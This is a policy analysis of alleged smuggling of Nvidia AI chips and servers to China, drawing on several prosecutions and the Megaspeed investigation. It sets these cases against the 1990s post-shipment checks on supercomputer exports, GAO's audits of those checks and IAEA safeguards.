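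The money came from China in wire transfers worth $3.89 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Four Americans charged with smuggling Nvidia GPUs and HPE supercomputers to China*. A bank might not have found these transfers to a Florida estate agency suspicious, because foreign buyers do purchase houses there. The payments out of the account were more suspicious, because an estate agency has little reason to spend millions of dollars at a computer dealer. One defendant tried to change the company's name to "Janford AI Solutions Realty" in May 2025, according to FOX 13's *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China*. A dealer would still have had good reason to ask a company with that name where the chips were going.

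Prosecutors allege that the fourth defendant, who ran an Alabama distributor licensed to sell Nvidia chips, supplied Janford and already knew about the scheme. If so, a check that relied on the seller would have failed, as with MKS's Shanghai office. Nvidia or another supplier would have had to ask the distributor who its customers were. The four defendants are two American citizens and two Chinese nationals, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*. Their indictment in November 2025 is the latest known step in the case.

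According to the Justice Department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*, ALX Solutions, a company in El Monte, California, opened shortly after the United States began requiring licences for the chips. It sent at least 21 shipments to freight forwarders and shipping companies in Singapore and Malaysia. None of these firms paid ALX, which instead received money from companies in Hong Kong and China, including $1 million from one Chinese company in January 2024.

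The only companies with an apparent interest in the chips were in Hong Kong and China. The freight forwarders were not the end users, and their lack of payments might have had an innocent explanation, because a forwarder doesn't normally pay for goods that it only handles. Investigators found the mismatch by comparing the forwarders' names, which customs officers could see, with the payers' names, which ALX's bank could see. Neither set of names was very suspicious alone. Investigators also searched ALX's office and seized phones with messages about sending controlled chips to China through Malaysia.

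The ALX prosecution has probably led to a conviction. *Calif. Resident Pleads Guilty To Shipping AI Chips To China* (Clough, 2026) reports that a Chinese national living in Southern California pleaded guilty in Los Angeles on 16 January 2026 to conspiring to export AI chips worth "tens of millions of dollars". *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026) reports that in June the same court sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day for such a conspiracy. The link to ALX is an inference from the court, the charge and the value, which all fit one of its two defendants.

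In the newest case, which is also much larger, federal agents arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, near Los Angeles, on 1 October 2026. Prosecutors accuse him of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China (Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026)). He is charged with conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggling and conspiracy to launder money. He allegedly told manufacturers that the end users were in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, then used freight forwarders there to send the servers on to China (Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026)).

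One purchase order was for 27 servers with H100 chips, at about $7.6 million. A packing list showed them going from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, an alleged co-conspirator told a Malaysian government official by email that all 27 had gone to China. If the email is genuine, the official had information that American officials would have wanted. But the official may not have had a rule to enforce, since Malaysia has required export permits for such chips only since July 2025.

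Earthmade also received more than $176 million in 2024 from two shipping companies in Malaysia. This reverses the pattern at ALX and seems stranger. Shipping companies that spend this much on servers are either acting for somebody else or have entered a new business, and the seller should find out which.

### Relabelled chips in Operation Gatekeeper

The Justice Department announced an investigation called Operation Gatekeeper in December 2025. Alan Hao Hsu, a businessman from the Houston area, and his company Hao Global had pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports on 10 October. According to the department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. They falsified shipping papers, and Hsu and his company received more than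 $50 million in wire transfers that originated in China.

The $160 million figure includes chips that never reached China. Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth did, according to *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*, a report from the local news site Covering Katy. If so, using $160 million as the value of smuggled chips overstates this case about threefold.

The Justice Department attributes the relabelling to the case against a second man, Fanyue Gong, who owns a technology company in New York, though press accounts often also link it to the whole $160 million. Straw purchasers, who buy for somebody else while claiming to buy for themselves, allegedly obtained the chips by saying they were for American customers or for countries where no licence was needed. Workers in American warehouses then allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a nonexistent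 company, "SANDKYAN", and the export papers described the goods as generic computer parts.

Exporters have to classify goods under a customs code, and officials use the codes to choose which consignments to examine. A false code can keep AI chips out of a search for them, but it doesn't change their price. At about $30,000 a chip, ten chips are worth $300,000, a lot for a small box of generic parts. If the exporter declares a low value to fit the false description, the declaration won't match the bank records. Customs officers rarely have those records at the border, so they are more likely to find the mismatch after something else has made them suspicious.

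An officer who opened a box and looked up the brand would have found no manufacturer. The missing labels would have made it harder to connect the chips with their original sale, as the missing serial numbers did with the gauges that went to Iran. But relabelling also created witnesses. Benlin Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a large Beijing IT company, allegedly helped to recruit people to inspect the relabelled chips for a Hong Kong logistics firm. He allegedly agreed to tell the inspectors not to say that the goods were going to China. After officials detained some of the equipment, he allegedly joined discussions about what to tell the officials to get it released.

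The Wire China reported in March 2026 that Gong and Yuan had pleaded not guilty. Hsu was due to be sentenced on 18 February 2026 and faced up to ten years in prison. The Justice Department announced the operation on the same day that President Trump said he would allow H200 sales to approved Chinese customers, so many of the smuggled chips were of a model that the government was about to license. The offence still mattered, because BIS would have known who the buyer was in an approved sale.

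### Servers sent through other Asian countries

In August 2026 prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, brought charges over servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips. AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026) lists an Nvidia manager and two Super Micro employees among the nine defendants, while Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) reports eight defendants. According to the prosecutors, 74 servers reached China, 50 of them through Indonesia, eight through Japan and then Hong Kong, and 16 directly. Another 56 never left Taiwan.

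Some defendants allegedly set up the Japanese company that handled the eight servers, and some allegedly created fake websites. A careful seller could have checked the company's age in the Japanese register and tried to confirm its business with someone other than the buyer. The 16 servers that went directly to China must have had export papers that named China or gave a false destination or description, or had no export papers at all.

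Staff had to visit the customer for any purchase of more than eight high-end servers, according to the prosecutors' document. The group that went through Japan contained exactly eight. Nobody has said publicly whether the company bought them in one order. An order at the limit deserves a closer check, and a seller can easily add up a customer's orders over several months. A visit is less useful if the seller's own staff are involved. Prosecutors call the Nvidia manager the "key figure" who authorised the release of the chips, and are seeking the maximum five-year sentence for him and three others. None of this has been proved in court. Nvidia says it will work with the authorities to resolve the allegations, and Super Micro attributes the arrests of its two former employees to its own cooperation.

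A power contract would have helped only moderately here. Even if each server drew only the 10.2 kilowatts of an older H100 server, the 50 servers in the Indonesian route would have needed about half a megawatt. That would show up in an electricity bill, but an existing data centre might easily have had it to spare. A seller would need to see a contract giving this customer the right to use the space and power, and confirm it with the data centre.

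Some orders fail earlier. In another American case, prosecutors charged a Chinese national and two US citizens over attempts to buy servers in the names of Thai companies. One defendant sought 500 servers in April 2024 and signed a certificate naming a Thai company as the end user, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two US Citizens Charged*. That order failed, as did one from October 2023. In a June 2023 message, one of the three told the others that "they just need more details about your company, customers, revenue", which suggests that a seller's routine questions were already causing them difficulty. Cases like this become public only because investigators obtained the messages, and most failed orders presumably leave no public trace.

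### Megaspeed and the question of ownership

Megaspeed International, the Singapore cloud company whose Malaysian arm worried Malaysia's trade minister, is much harder to assess than Janford. It belonged to Nvidia's partner programme and was the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in South-East Asia. Through its affiliates, it imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg figures in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. A cloud company can have a legitimate reason to buy that much, but American investigators want to know whether all the hardware stayed where Megaspeed said it was.

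Megaspeed's ownership matters even if none of its chips went to China, because it would have needed a licence for them if its parent company were Chinese. C4ADS, an American non-profit funded mostly by the US government, examined the ownership records, and Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* summarises its findings. The Chinese gaming firm 7Road Holdings owned Megaspeed until 2023, when another Singapore company, Swiftdata, bought it. C4ADS could not establish who owns Swiftdata.

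Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman also known as Huang Le, was for a time Megaspeed's main shareholder during its change of ownership. (She is not related to Nvidia's chief executive.) The Straits Times reports that she was a director from March to November 2023, and Megaspeed says that she left the company on 30 August 2025. C4ADS thinks she may still be in control, partly because a 2025 conference listed her as chairwoman. The listing is some evidence of this, but if the conference took place before the end of August, it shows only that she had a larger role than her brief directorship implies. Her influence alone also would not prove that the company had a Chinese parent in the legal sense.

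A company register usually lists only the immediate shareholder, here Swiftdata, which tells a seller very little about who is behind the buyer. Before selling billions of dollars of equipment, Nvidia could have asked for evidence of who was behind Swiftdata and refused to sell until it was satisfied. The ownership also changed the year after the first chip controls, which is a reason to inquire, although 7Road may have had an ordinary commercial reason to sell.

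An unnamed person cited in The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* said that Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance to rent computing power, and took a pledge over some of their assets in return. The person described such arrangements as common. A prepayment would explain how a company as young as Megaspeed could afford so many chips. It would also fit the possibility that the chips stayed in South-East Asia and a Chinese company rented them, which BIS's earlier advice appeared to allow. However, GZERO Media reports that Megaspeed allegedly acquired servers that ended up with a technology company in Shanghai.

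Electricity records could help decide between the two accounts. At about $281,000 a server, the price in the Earthmade order, $4.6 billion would buy some 16,000 servers. At roughly $540,000 a server, the price implied by the Taiwanese case, where 74 servers were worth roughly $40 million, it would buy about 8,500. Those 8,500 servers would draw about 87 megawatts at 10.2 kilowatts each, before cooling. Some of the hardware may have been networking equipment, and some servers may have been in storage. But a company running most of what it bought would need very large power contracts, which an investigator could compare with the import records country by country.

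US authorities began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for records of its sales to the company, and Nvidia stopped selling to it the following month, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. The case passed from Commerce to the Justice Department late that year. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the transfer came after Nvidia's lawyers contacted the Commerce agents. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure.

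Singapore is investigating whether Megaspeed made false declarations about its server purchases, and whether servers that went to Malaysia then went elsewhere. American and Singaporean officials jointly inspected Megaspeed's premises in 2025 and questioned Alice Huang, but Singapore did not find enough evidence to charge her. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong says Megaspeed's chips "did not even enter Singapore", according to The Korea Times. He also says Singapore does not enforce American export controls but does not want companies to use Singapore to evade them. Singapore can pursue a false declaration under its own law wherever the chips are, but the offence would be difficult to prove without evidence from the countries that received them.

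On 23 November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed, Swiftdata, Apex and four related companies to the Entity List, citing a "significant risk" that they would divert advanced chips. BIS can make such a finding on much less evidence than a conviction requires. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argues that the listing omits a footnote that usually extends such bans to foreign-made goods containing American technology. BIS disagrees and says it is now illegal to export any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed, wherever the chip was made. Alibaba calls the listing of Apex an error and says that Apex has never diverted restricted chips.

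Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and announced on 12 November that it had hired an American law firm to review its compliance and inventory all its chips. The inventory could be strong evidence in its favour if the lawyers match each chip to a sale and let investigators verify the result. As of early December 2026, Megaspeed was still under criminal investigation.

### Estimates of how many chips reached China

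Nobody has a direct count of smuggled chips. The available figures measure different things, and the largest depend on undecided court cases.

| Source | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| C4ADS, procurement records | $1.7 million | 56 chips bought by Chinese institutions, July 2025 to January 2026 |
| C4ADS, earlier study from 2024 | $6.48 million | Similar purchases over several years |
| C4ADS, trade records | $13.4 million | Chips routed through countries including Vietnam, India and Malaysia, 2022 to 2025 |
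| C4ADS, Megaspeed | $4.6 billion | Nvidia hardware imported by one company, 2023 to 2025 |
| Epoch AI | About a third, possibly most | Smuggled chips' share of China's AI computing power |
| US prosecutors | About $3 billion | Sum of the values in the main American cases, including attempts |

C4ADS could use procurement records because Chinese universities and research institutes publish many of their purchases, and American law as it applies in China does not prohibit buying an American chip there. The records are good evidence that particular chips arrived, but they cover only published contracts that name the chip. According to Tom's Hardware, the chips are often part of large contracts with several suppliers, so C4ADS probably missed many. A private company that buys servers for its own data centre would not appear in the records.

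The trade records cover more of the journey but are weaker evidence. C4ADS found a consistent pattern of chips moving through South-East Asia and India. Some went on to Hong Kong, where two companies dominated imports. One of them traded $8.7 million of chips on a single day in March 2025, shortly before the United States tightened its rules. But Vietnam also has plants that test chips, so a shipment from Taiwan to Vietnam may be part of ordinary manufacturing. Several high-value entries lacked a weight or an insurance value, or gave suspiciously round prices. C4ADS also counted only chips that the records named, so it could not detect goods like those in Operation Gatekeeper, which were shipped as generic computer parts.

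Megaspeed's $4.6 billion makes up more than 99 per cent of the value that C4ADS reports. The other three figures total about $22 million. The $4.6 billion covers imports into South-East Asia, and C4ADS has not shown how much of that continued to China. If Megaspeed diverted everything, its imports would represent roughly 70,000 to 130,000 chips at the server prices above. If it diverted nothing, the documented total would be only about $22 million. Headlines about billions of dollars of smuggled chips are therefore based largely on an unfinished investigation.

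Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that smuggled chips provide around a third of China's AI computing power, and possibly most of it. Their share of the number of chips could be much lower. The H20, which Nvidia designed for sale to China, has a TPP of about 2,400, while an H100 has nearly 16,000. If a third of China's computing power came from smuggled H100s and the rest from H20s, the H100s would make up only about 7 per cent of the chips. Analysts who undercount Chinese-made chips will also overestimate the smuggled share, even if they count the smuggled chips correctly.

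The total for US prosecutors adds up the amounts in their separate cases. The Super Micro case, at about $2.5 billion, makes up more than four-fifths of it. The total could be too high for the known cases, because it includes orders that never reached China and most of the allegations are untested. It could also be far too low for smuggling as a whole, because it leaves out every scheme that investigators have not found.

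Dollar values and chip counts can both be misleading when the chips differ in computing power. Janford's 400 A100s have a combined TPP of about 2 million. If the 74 servers in the Taiwanese case held eight B300s each, they contained 592 chips with a combined TPP of about 32 million. That would be about 16 times as much computing power from about one and a half times as many chips.

None of these figures should include licensed sales or rented computing. Washington approved roughly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers, far more than Megaspeed imported, but none had shipped by May 2026, and Nvidia has since halted its H200 shipments to China, according to Lau and colleagues. Rented chips are easier to count by mistake, because import records don't distinguish them from chips that are later smuggled.

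### Nvidia's position

Nvidia used to sound much more confident about where its chips were. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that its servers were too big to smuggle. In November 2025, after the Janford arrests, a spokesman called smuggling "extremely difficult and risky" and pointed out that Nvidia does not support or repair restricted products (Maruccia, *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*). Huang told Bloomberg that month that the company had found "no diversion" of its chips to China.

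By then the ALX complaint had been public for about three months, and Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed five months earlier. Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned Huang under oath on 3 December 2026, and he replied that, at the time, "we did not believe Megaspeed diverted chips to China" (Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*). He maintained that his statements had been truthful. His reply may accurately describe what Nvidia believed about one customer, but it does not support a general assurance about all of Nvidia's chips.

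Huang now accepts that smuggling happens. He told the committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled, with our chips in it," according to Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*. He still says that Nvidia has found no proof against Megaspeed and has never knowingly diverted chips. But he also disclosed that Megaspeed had blocked some of Nvidia's inspections, which makes the lack of proof less meaningful. Servers often stay in their boxes for weeks or months before installation, and Nvidia's staff got the impression that Megaspeed "didn't want us to look at all the boxes", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

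Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's main defence is that the supply chain is too long for one company to follow. Nvidia sells chips to server makers, who sell to distributors and cloud companies, who may sell them again. Huang attributes the smuggling to "our customers' customers' customer". In his opening statement, quoted in KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026), he said that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and asked for a partnership between industry and government.

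The argument is convincing for a scheme like Janford's, in which the chips passed through a distributor to a small firm that Nvidia may never have heard of. Nvidia has no contract with such a buyer and cannot see its bank account or customs declarations. The argument is much weaker for Megaspeed, an official partner whose ownership Nvidia could have investigated before the first sale. In the Taiwanese case, if the prosecutors are right, the failure was inside Nvidia.

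Nvidia has also begun to require some customers to run software that tracks its chips, which suggests that a seller can still act after delivery. The Justice Department has sent the company subpoenas in its smuggling investigations, but a person familiar with the matter told NPR that investigators do not regard Nvidia as a target.

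## Checking goods after delivery: nuclear-related exports and supercomputers

Megaspeed let Nvidia's staff in but blocked some of their inspections. American officials had similar trouble in the 1990s when they visited buyers for post-shipment verifications. Much of the public evidence about these visits comes from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audited the Commerce Department's programme several times between 1998 and 2004. Many of the checks were on fast computers, which the United States controlled partly because they can help design nuclear weapons.

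### How a visit runs

Commerce cannot visit every buyer, so it has to choose which ones to check. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2004), it considered the destination, the item, the end use and the companies involved. It gave priority to "choke-point" technologies, which would significantly advance a weapons programme or which terrorists and those running weapons programmes were known to want.

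It then needed access. Russia and Hong Kong did not ask for notice of visits, although Russian government bodies sometimes wanted to clear them in advance. India refused access to some sites until 2003, and China limited the number of visits each year. Agents also had to arrange a meeting with the company. This notice gives a dishonest buyer time to bring an item back from elsewhere, but agents who arrive unannounced may find nobody there to show it to them.

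Commerce usually sent agents from the United States. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) describes teams of two who spent two or three weeks in a country or group of countries, where they also vetted prospective buyers and explained American rules to local firms. Teams made about 40 checks on each of three trips to India and Hong Kong in 2003. If those trips were of the usual length, the agents made roughly three or four checks a day.

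At the site, the agents compared the item's serial number with the manufacturer's. For a computer, their instructions were also to find out:

- whether anyone had upgraded it
- where it had gone, if the buyer had resold it
- who could use it remotely, and for what purpose
- whether security at the site seemed too strict for a commercial business
- whether there were signs of military ownership or weapons work.

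The agents then rated the visit favourable if the item was at the licensed address and was being used as stated, and unfavourable if they found a discrepancy, such as no business at the address. A "limited" rating meant they could not account for the whole shipment, as when an Indian company had moved a computer to its office in another city. An "inconclusive" rating meant they could not complete the check, for instance because the serial numbers did not match or the company would not let them in.

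Commerce described a check as "valid for the location and use of an item at one point in time". A matching serial number is good evidence that the buyer still has the item, but it does not show how the item was used before the visit or whether the buyer will sell it afterward. Agents can sometimes learn how a machine tool was recently used from half-finished parts beside it, but they can see much less by looking at a computer. In GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), officials from the Energy Department's laboratories say that it is easy to conceal how a computer is being used. Experts could find out by examining its internal data, but this would be expensive and intrusive.

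Some export licences required the buyer to let inspectors review its programs and logs at short notice, or to accept remote electronic monitoring. But Commerce officials told GAO in 1998 that they no longer reviewed logs and made no short-notice visits or remote checks. They considered this monitoring the exporter's responsibility.

### American computers in Russian and Chinese laboratories

Fast computers are most useful to countries that already have nuclear weapons. A June 1998 Energy Department study, which GAO summarises, concluded that such computers would help China's nuclear weapons programme most, particularly if a treaty banned all nuclear tests, because designers could combine simulations with data from past tests. A new nuclear state would probably build simple weapons, and personal computers were adequate for designing those. The controls therefore did more to slow improvements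 in existing arsenals than to stop a country from building its first bomb.

The United States measured computer performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Under rules from January 1996, an exporter could send a computer of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence to a civilian buyer in about 50 countries, including Russia, China, India and Israel. For buyers involved in military or weapons work, the limit was 2,000 MTOPS. The exporter had to decide which kind of buyer it had.

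In January 1997 Russia's atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, announced that his ministry had bought American supercomputers for its weapons laboratories. Silicon Graphics, a Californian company, had supplied four of them to a laboratory known as Chelyabinsk-70. Silicon Graphics (1997) said it had believed it needed no licence because the buyer had said it would use the computers to model radioactive water pollution and the atmosphere, and to study the safety of nuclear power plants. The company pleaded guilty to two felony charges in 2003 and agreed to pay $1 million in criminal fines, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security.

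A visit might not have exposed this sale, because the machines were at the institute that had ordered them, and it could plausibly have been doing the civil work as well. The company's error was to treat the institute, a nuclear weapons laboratory, as a civilian buyer. *Selling US Supercomputers* (Milhollin, 1997) pointed out that a Commerce Department guide for exporters had listed the development of nuclear weapons as the institute's product line. Milhollin, who campaigned for stricter controls, thought Washington would probably not have known about the sales if the minister had not boasted of them.

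IBM's Moscow subsidiary knew much more about its customer. According to the Justice Department statement in USIS Washington File's *IBM Unit Fined $8.5 Million for Computer Exports to Russia* (1998), IBM applied in February 1996 for a licence to sell one computer to Arzamas-16, another weapons laboratory. IBM planned to ship it from Germany, but the German government refused in May. The subsidiary then sold 16 smaller computers, with fast switches to connect them, to Ofort, a Russian firm affiliated with the laboratory's agent. The computers went by truck from the Netherlands to Arzamas-16 in October 1996, and an IBM employee helped install them. A seventeenth followed in February 1997.

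The subsidiary pleaded guilty in July 1998 and received the maximum criminal fine of $8.5 million. *IBM Unit Admits It Made Illegal Sales* (Miller, 1998) reports that it had told IBM's headquarters the machines were for oil field research. Russia refused to return the machines. IBM's headquarters, like MKS's, had relied on false information from a local office.

In a third case, Sun Microsystems sold a server to a Hong Kong firm, which needed no American licence to receive it. A Commerce Department official said the firm had resold it to a scientific institute near Beijing, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Is China Diverting High Technology to US Foes?* In June 1997 American officials determined that the server was at a military institute in Changsha, about 1,300 kilometres to the south. The Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control's *Supercomputer Export Controls* (1997) identifies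 the institute as a defence university run by the Chinese army. Disarmament Diplomacy's *China Returns Supercomputer, Adopts New Rules in Advance of Summit* (1997) reports that China asked in September to send the server back, after the Secretary of State raised the matter.

The same Commerce official, William Reinsch, said the case "shows that the system works". The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Guess Who's Misusing a Computer?* replied that officials had looked for the computer only because congressional committees asked them to. A routine visit is unlikely to have found the computer, because China did not allow such visits at the time.

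In December 2003, Sun settled the 24 charges, which covered several exports, and paid a fine of $269,000. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Sun Microsystems, Inc. Settles Charges over Unlicensed Exports* (2003), one charge was that Sun had altered an end-user certificate and submitted it in reply to a subpoena. The settlement was not a conviction, but the charge shows why an investigator should compare a seller's copy of a certificate with the buyer's.

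### A visit to every fast computer

Congress responded in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1998, which took effect in November 1997. Exporters had to notify Commerce before sending a computer of more than 2,000 MTOPS to any of the 50 countries, and Commerce or any of four other agencies could object within ten days. Commerce also had to visit every such computer after delivery, even if it had not needed a licence.

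American companies exported 390 of these computers in the first year. By the time Commerce reported to Congress, it had completed checks on 104 of them, or 27 per cent. It had checked 103 of the 199 machines outside China, but only one of the 191 in China.

China would not allow visits to the 105 computers that had arrived before June 1998, when the two governments agreed on an arrangement for such checks. Another 82 arrived later without the Chinese end-user certificate that the arrangement required. Commerce did not make exporters obtain these certificates until early 1999. Visits to the remaining three were pending.

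Even a visit under the arrangement offered limited assurance. *Export Controls* (Johnson, 2000), a GAO official's testimony to the Senate, sets out China's terms. American requests for checks were not binding, a Chinese ministry would carry out any check, and American diplomats could attend only by invitation. China would allow no check more than six months after a computer arrived, so the checks could not catch a buyer who waited seven months before moving a machine.

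Britain, Germany and France, all close allies, also objected to American inspectors on their territory and did not let US officials carry out post-shipment verifications. They did the checks themselves and passed on the results. The value of such a check depends on whether the host government wants to find a diversion, and the United States had good reason to think these three did. Germany and Switzerland have since set up programmes to check their own exports abroad, although these mainly concern weapons.

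Commerce rated all 104 completed checks favourable. It left out an unfinished check in which its staff found that a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military user. That discovery is the best evidence in GAO's 1999 audit that visits could catch a diversion, and leaving it out made the uniformly favourable results misleading.

The notices before shipment seem to have achieved more. Exporters sent 938 of them in just over a year, and the agencies objected to 101. Commerce approved only 16 of the resulting licence applications. It refused six and returned 79 without a decision, which in effect blocked the sales. Some of those buyers had cancelled their orders or switched to slower machines that needed no licence, so the agencies did not deny computing power to all 85. But the agencies could act while the exporter still had the computers, and could use intelligence that the exporter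 did not have.

### How ordinary computers overtook the threshold

The government raised the licence thresholds twice within four years of the 1996 rules. For the 50 countries, they were as follows:

| Announced | Military or weapons-related buyers | Civilian buyers |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 2,000 MTOPS | 7,000 MTOPS |
| July 1999 | 6,500 MTOPS | 12,300 MTOPS |
| February 2000 | 12,500 MTOPS | 20,000 MTOPS |

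In 1999 the president reported to Congress that the newly decontrolled computers had significant military uses and would have needed controls if they had not been so widely available. Nuclear blast simulations, for example, ran on computers of roughly 10,500 to 21,000 MTOPS. After February 2000 a civilian buyer in China could get a computer in most of that range without a licence.

Officials based the 1999 limits for military buyers on how fast they expected computers with four or eight Intel Pentium processors to be by July 2000. Johnson criticised the officials for relying on manufacturers' forecasts rather than actual sales. GAO had found in 1998 that American companies and their subsidiaries dominated the world market for fast computers, which suggests that controls on complete machines could still have had some effect.

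Controls on complete machines were easy to get round because the United States did not generally control the parts. By 2000 a company could send single processors of up to 3,500 MTOPS to civilian buyers in China and Russia. A buyer could add processors to a machine that was below the limit when it left the United States, or connect many ordinary computers into a cluster that shared the work. IBM's subsidiary had sold Arzamas-16 a network of this kind. In 1998 government agencies told GAO they had no evidence that countries of concern had illegally upgraded American machines, but this was weak reassurance because inspectors had seen few of the machines.

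Companies could also seek upgrades openly. Milhollin described an 8,840 MTOPS computer that Silicon Graphics sent to a Hong Kong university in December 1996, when the limit there was 10,000. Almost immediately, the company asked for permission to raise its speed to 11,770. Milhollin concluded that the company had intended the higher speed from the beginning. The timing supports his conclusion, although the company did seek permission.

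The threshold for required visits stayed at 2,000 MTOPS while the licence thresholds rose. One of the processors that needed no licence was already faster than that, so inspectors would soon have had to visit fairly ordinary computers. Commerce warned in 1999 that rising speeds and falling prices would make the visits impossible. GAO replied that Commerce had no analysis showing when this would happen. That criticism was fair, but Commerce's prediction was sound. In 2006 the Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* still listed repeal of the act's computer controls as something Congress might consider.

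### GAO's audit of 2004

GAO's later audit covered dual-use goods of all kinds. It examined 14 "countries of concern", each chosen because it appeared on at least five of twelve government lists of countries linked to terrorism or weapons proliferation. In fiscal years 2000 to 2002, Commerce approved 7,680 licences for these countries and completed 428 checks, equal to about 6 per cent of the number of licences. Some checks were on goods that had not needed a licence, so the share of licences checked was slightly lower.

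A low rate of checks can still deter a regular customer. If Commerce had chosen licences to check at random, a buyer with ten licences would have had a 44 per cent chance of at least one visit. Instead, it concentrated on the most sensitive goods, and 72 per cent of the checks included a choke-point item.

Agents rated 82 per cent of the 428 checks favourable, but in 62 of these, more than one in six, no agent had seen the item. In January 2003 agents visited a Russian company that had imported thermal imaging cameras for demonstrations. All but one of the cameras were elsewhere in the country, and the agents gave a favourable rating based on the company's word. Agents carried out 104 of the checks at an importer's office rather than at the end user's site.

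GAO gave three reasons for calling the assurance from these checks "limited". One was that agents often did not check whether buyers were obeying the conditions on their licences, although 99 per cent of licences to these countries had them. A condition might forbid military use, or limit how fine a circuit a chipmaking machine could produce. Of 25 companies that GAO interviewed or visited, nine said that American officials had not raised the conditions, and only five had a copy of them. One Indian company gave GAO its sales contract when asked for the conditions.

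Many agents lacked the training to judge compliance. More than three-quarters of the 26 who answered a survey had no training in electronics, telecommunications or several other fields that together accounted for 89 per cent of the checks. By contrast, in February 2003 a team of government engineers spent a day learning about a set of chipmaking tools, then inspected them in China and found that the company had met its conditions.

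GAO's second reason was restricted access, above all in China. In September 2003 a Chinese official said that a new arrangement being negotiated would extend visits to more kinds of goods, and the two governments reached an understanding on end-use visits in 2004. GAO still had doubts about checks in China in September 2008, when it warned that problems with a programme for pre-approved Chinese buyers might limit Commerce's ability to ensure that those buyers used semiconductor equipment as intended.

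The third reason was that an unfavourable check had little effect. Commerce put 53 companies on an internal watch list after 81 unfavourable checks worldwide, but those companies could still obtain licences. A senior official explained that an unfavourable check was only the opinion of two individuals. Officials also said that no closed enforcement case had begun with a check, although their database did not record how cases started.

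Commerce replied that GAO expected too much of a single tool. It argued that visits also informed later licensing decisions, and that it had recently refused a licence because a check had found the buyer diverting crime-control equipment to China. This is a reasonable defence of having a programme, but not of giving favourable ratings to goods that nobody had seen. Commerce conceded the second point and said that its new procedures, in place since June 2003, would not allow such ratings. The procedures also required agents to have training before each trip, and two agents had received it by December 2003.

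### How nuclear safeguards differ

IAEA inspectors have much stronger powers over nuclear material. A non-nuclear-weapon state that has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty must accept safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear material, so inspectors do not have to negotiate each visit. They also put seals on containers and install cameras, so that on the next visit they can see whether anybody has opened or moved anything.

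Plant operators must also keep accounts of their material, which inspectors compare with their own measurements. Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of uranium, receives 50 and ships 40. It should have 110 left. If inspectors measure 108, the operator must explain the 2-kilogram difference, even though it may be a measurement error. Commerce had no comparable running account of computers. For most of the 390 machines exported in the first year of the 1998 act, it had a record of the export but no visit.

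Computers should be easier to account for than uranium, since an inspector can count them and read their serial numbers. Checking how they have been used is harder. Enriching uranium beyond the declared level changes the material in a way that a laboratory can measure from a sample, but a computer that has simulated a nuclear explosion looks the same as one that has forecast the weather.

Safeguards also have limits. Anthony and colleagues explain that the IAEA accounts for material in a state's declared facilities, which may not be enough to show whether a facility's purpose is civil or military. A state can also learn to make and reprocess fuel under safeguards, then use those skills for weapons later. North Korea extracted plutonium with a reactor it had acquired ostensibly for peaceful research, and in 2003 it became the first state to withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

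## Checking AI servers after delivery

BIS still inspects exported goods in person, as the Commerce Department did with fast computers in the 1990s. Staff from the companies that sell AI servers also inspect them. Prosecutors allege that in 2025 one group of smugglers prepared fake servers to show both groups of inspectors.

### BIS officers and their workload

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. All but 54 were post-shipment verifications. Export control officers, BIS staff stationed at American embassies and consulates, carried out about 88 per cent of the checks, or roughly 1,620. The officers carried out just over 1,400 the year before, according to the findings of a bill listed on congress.wiki, an unofficial guide to American legislation.

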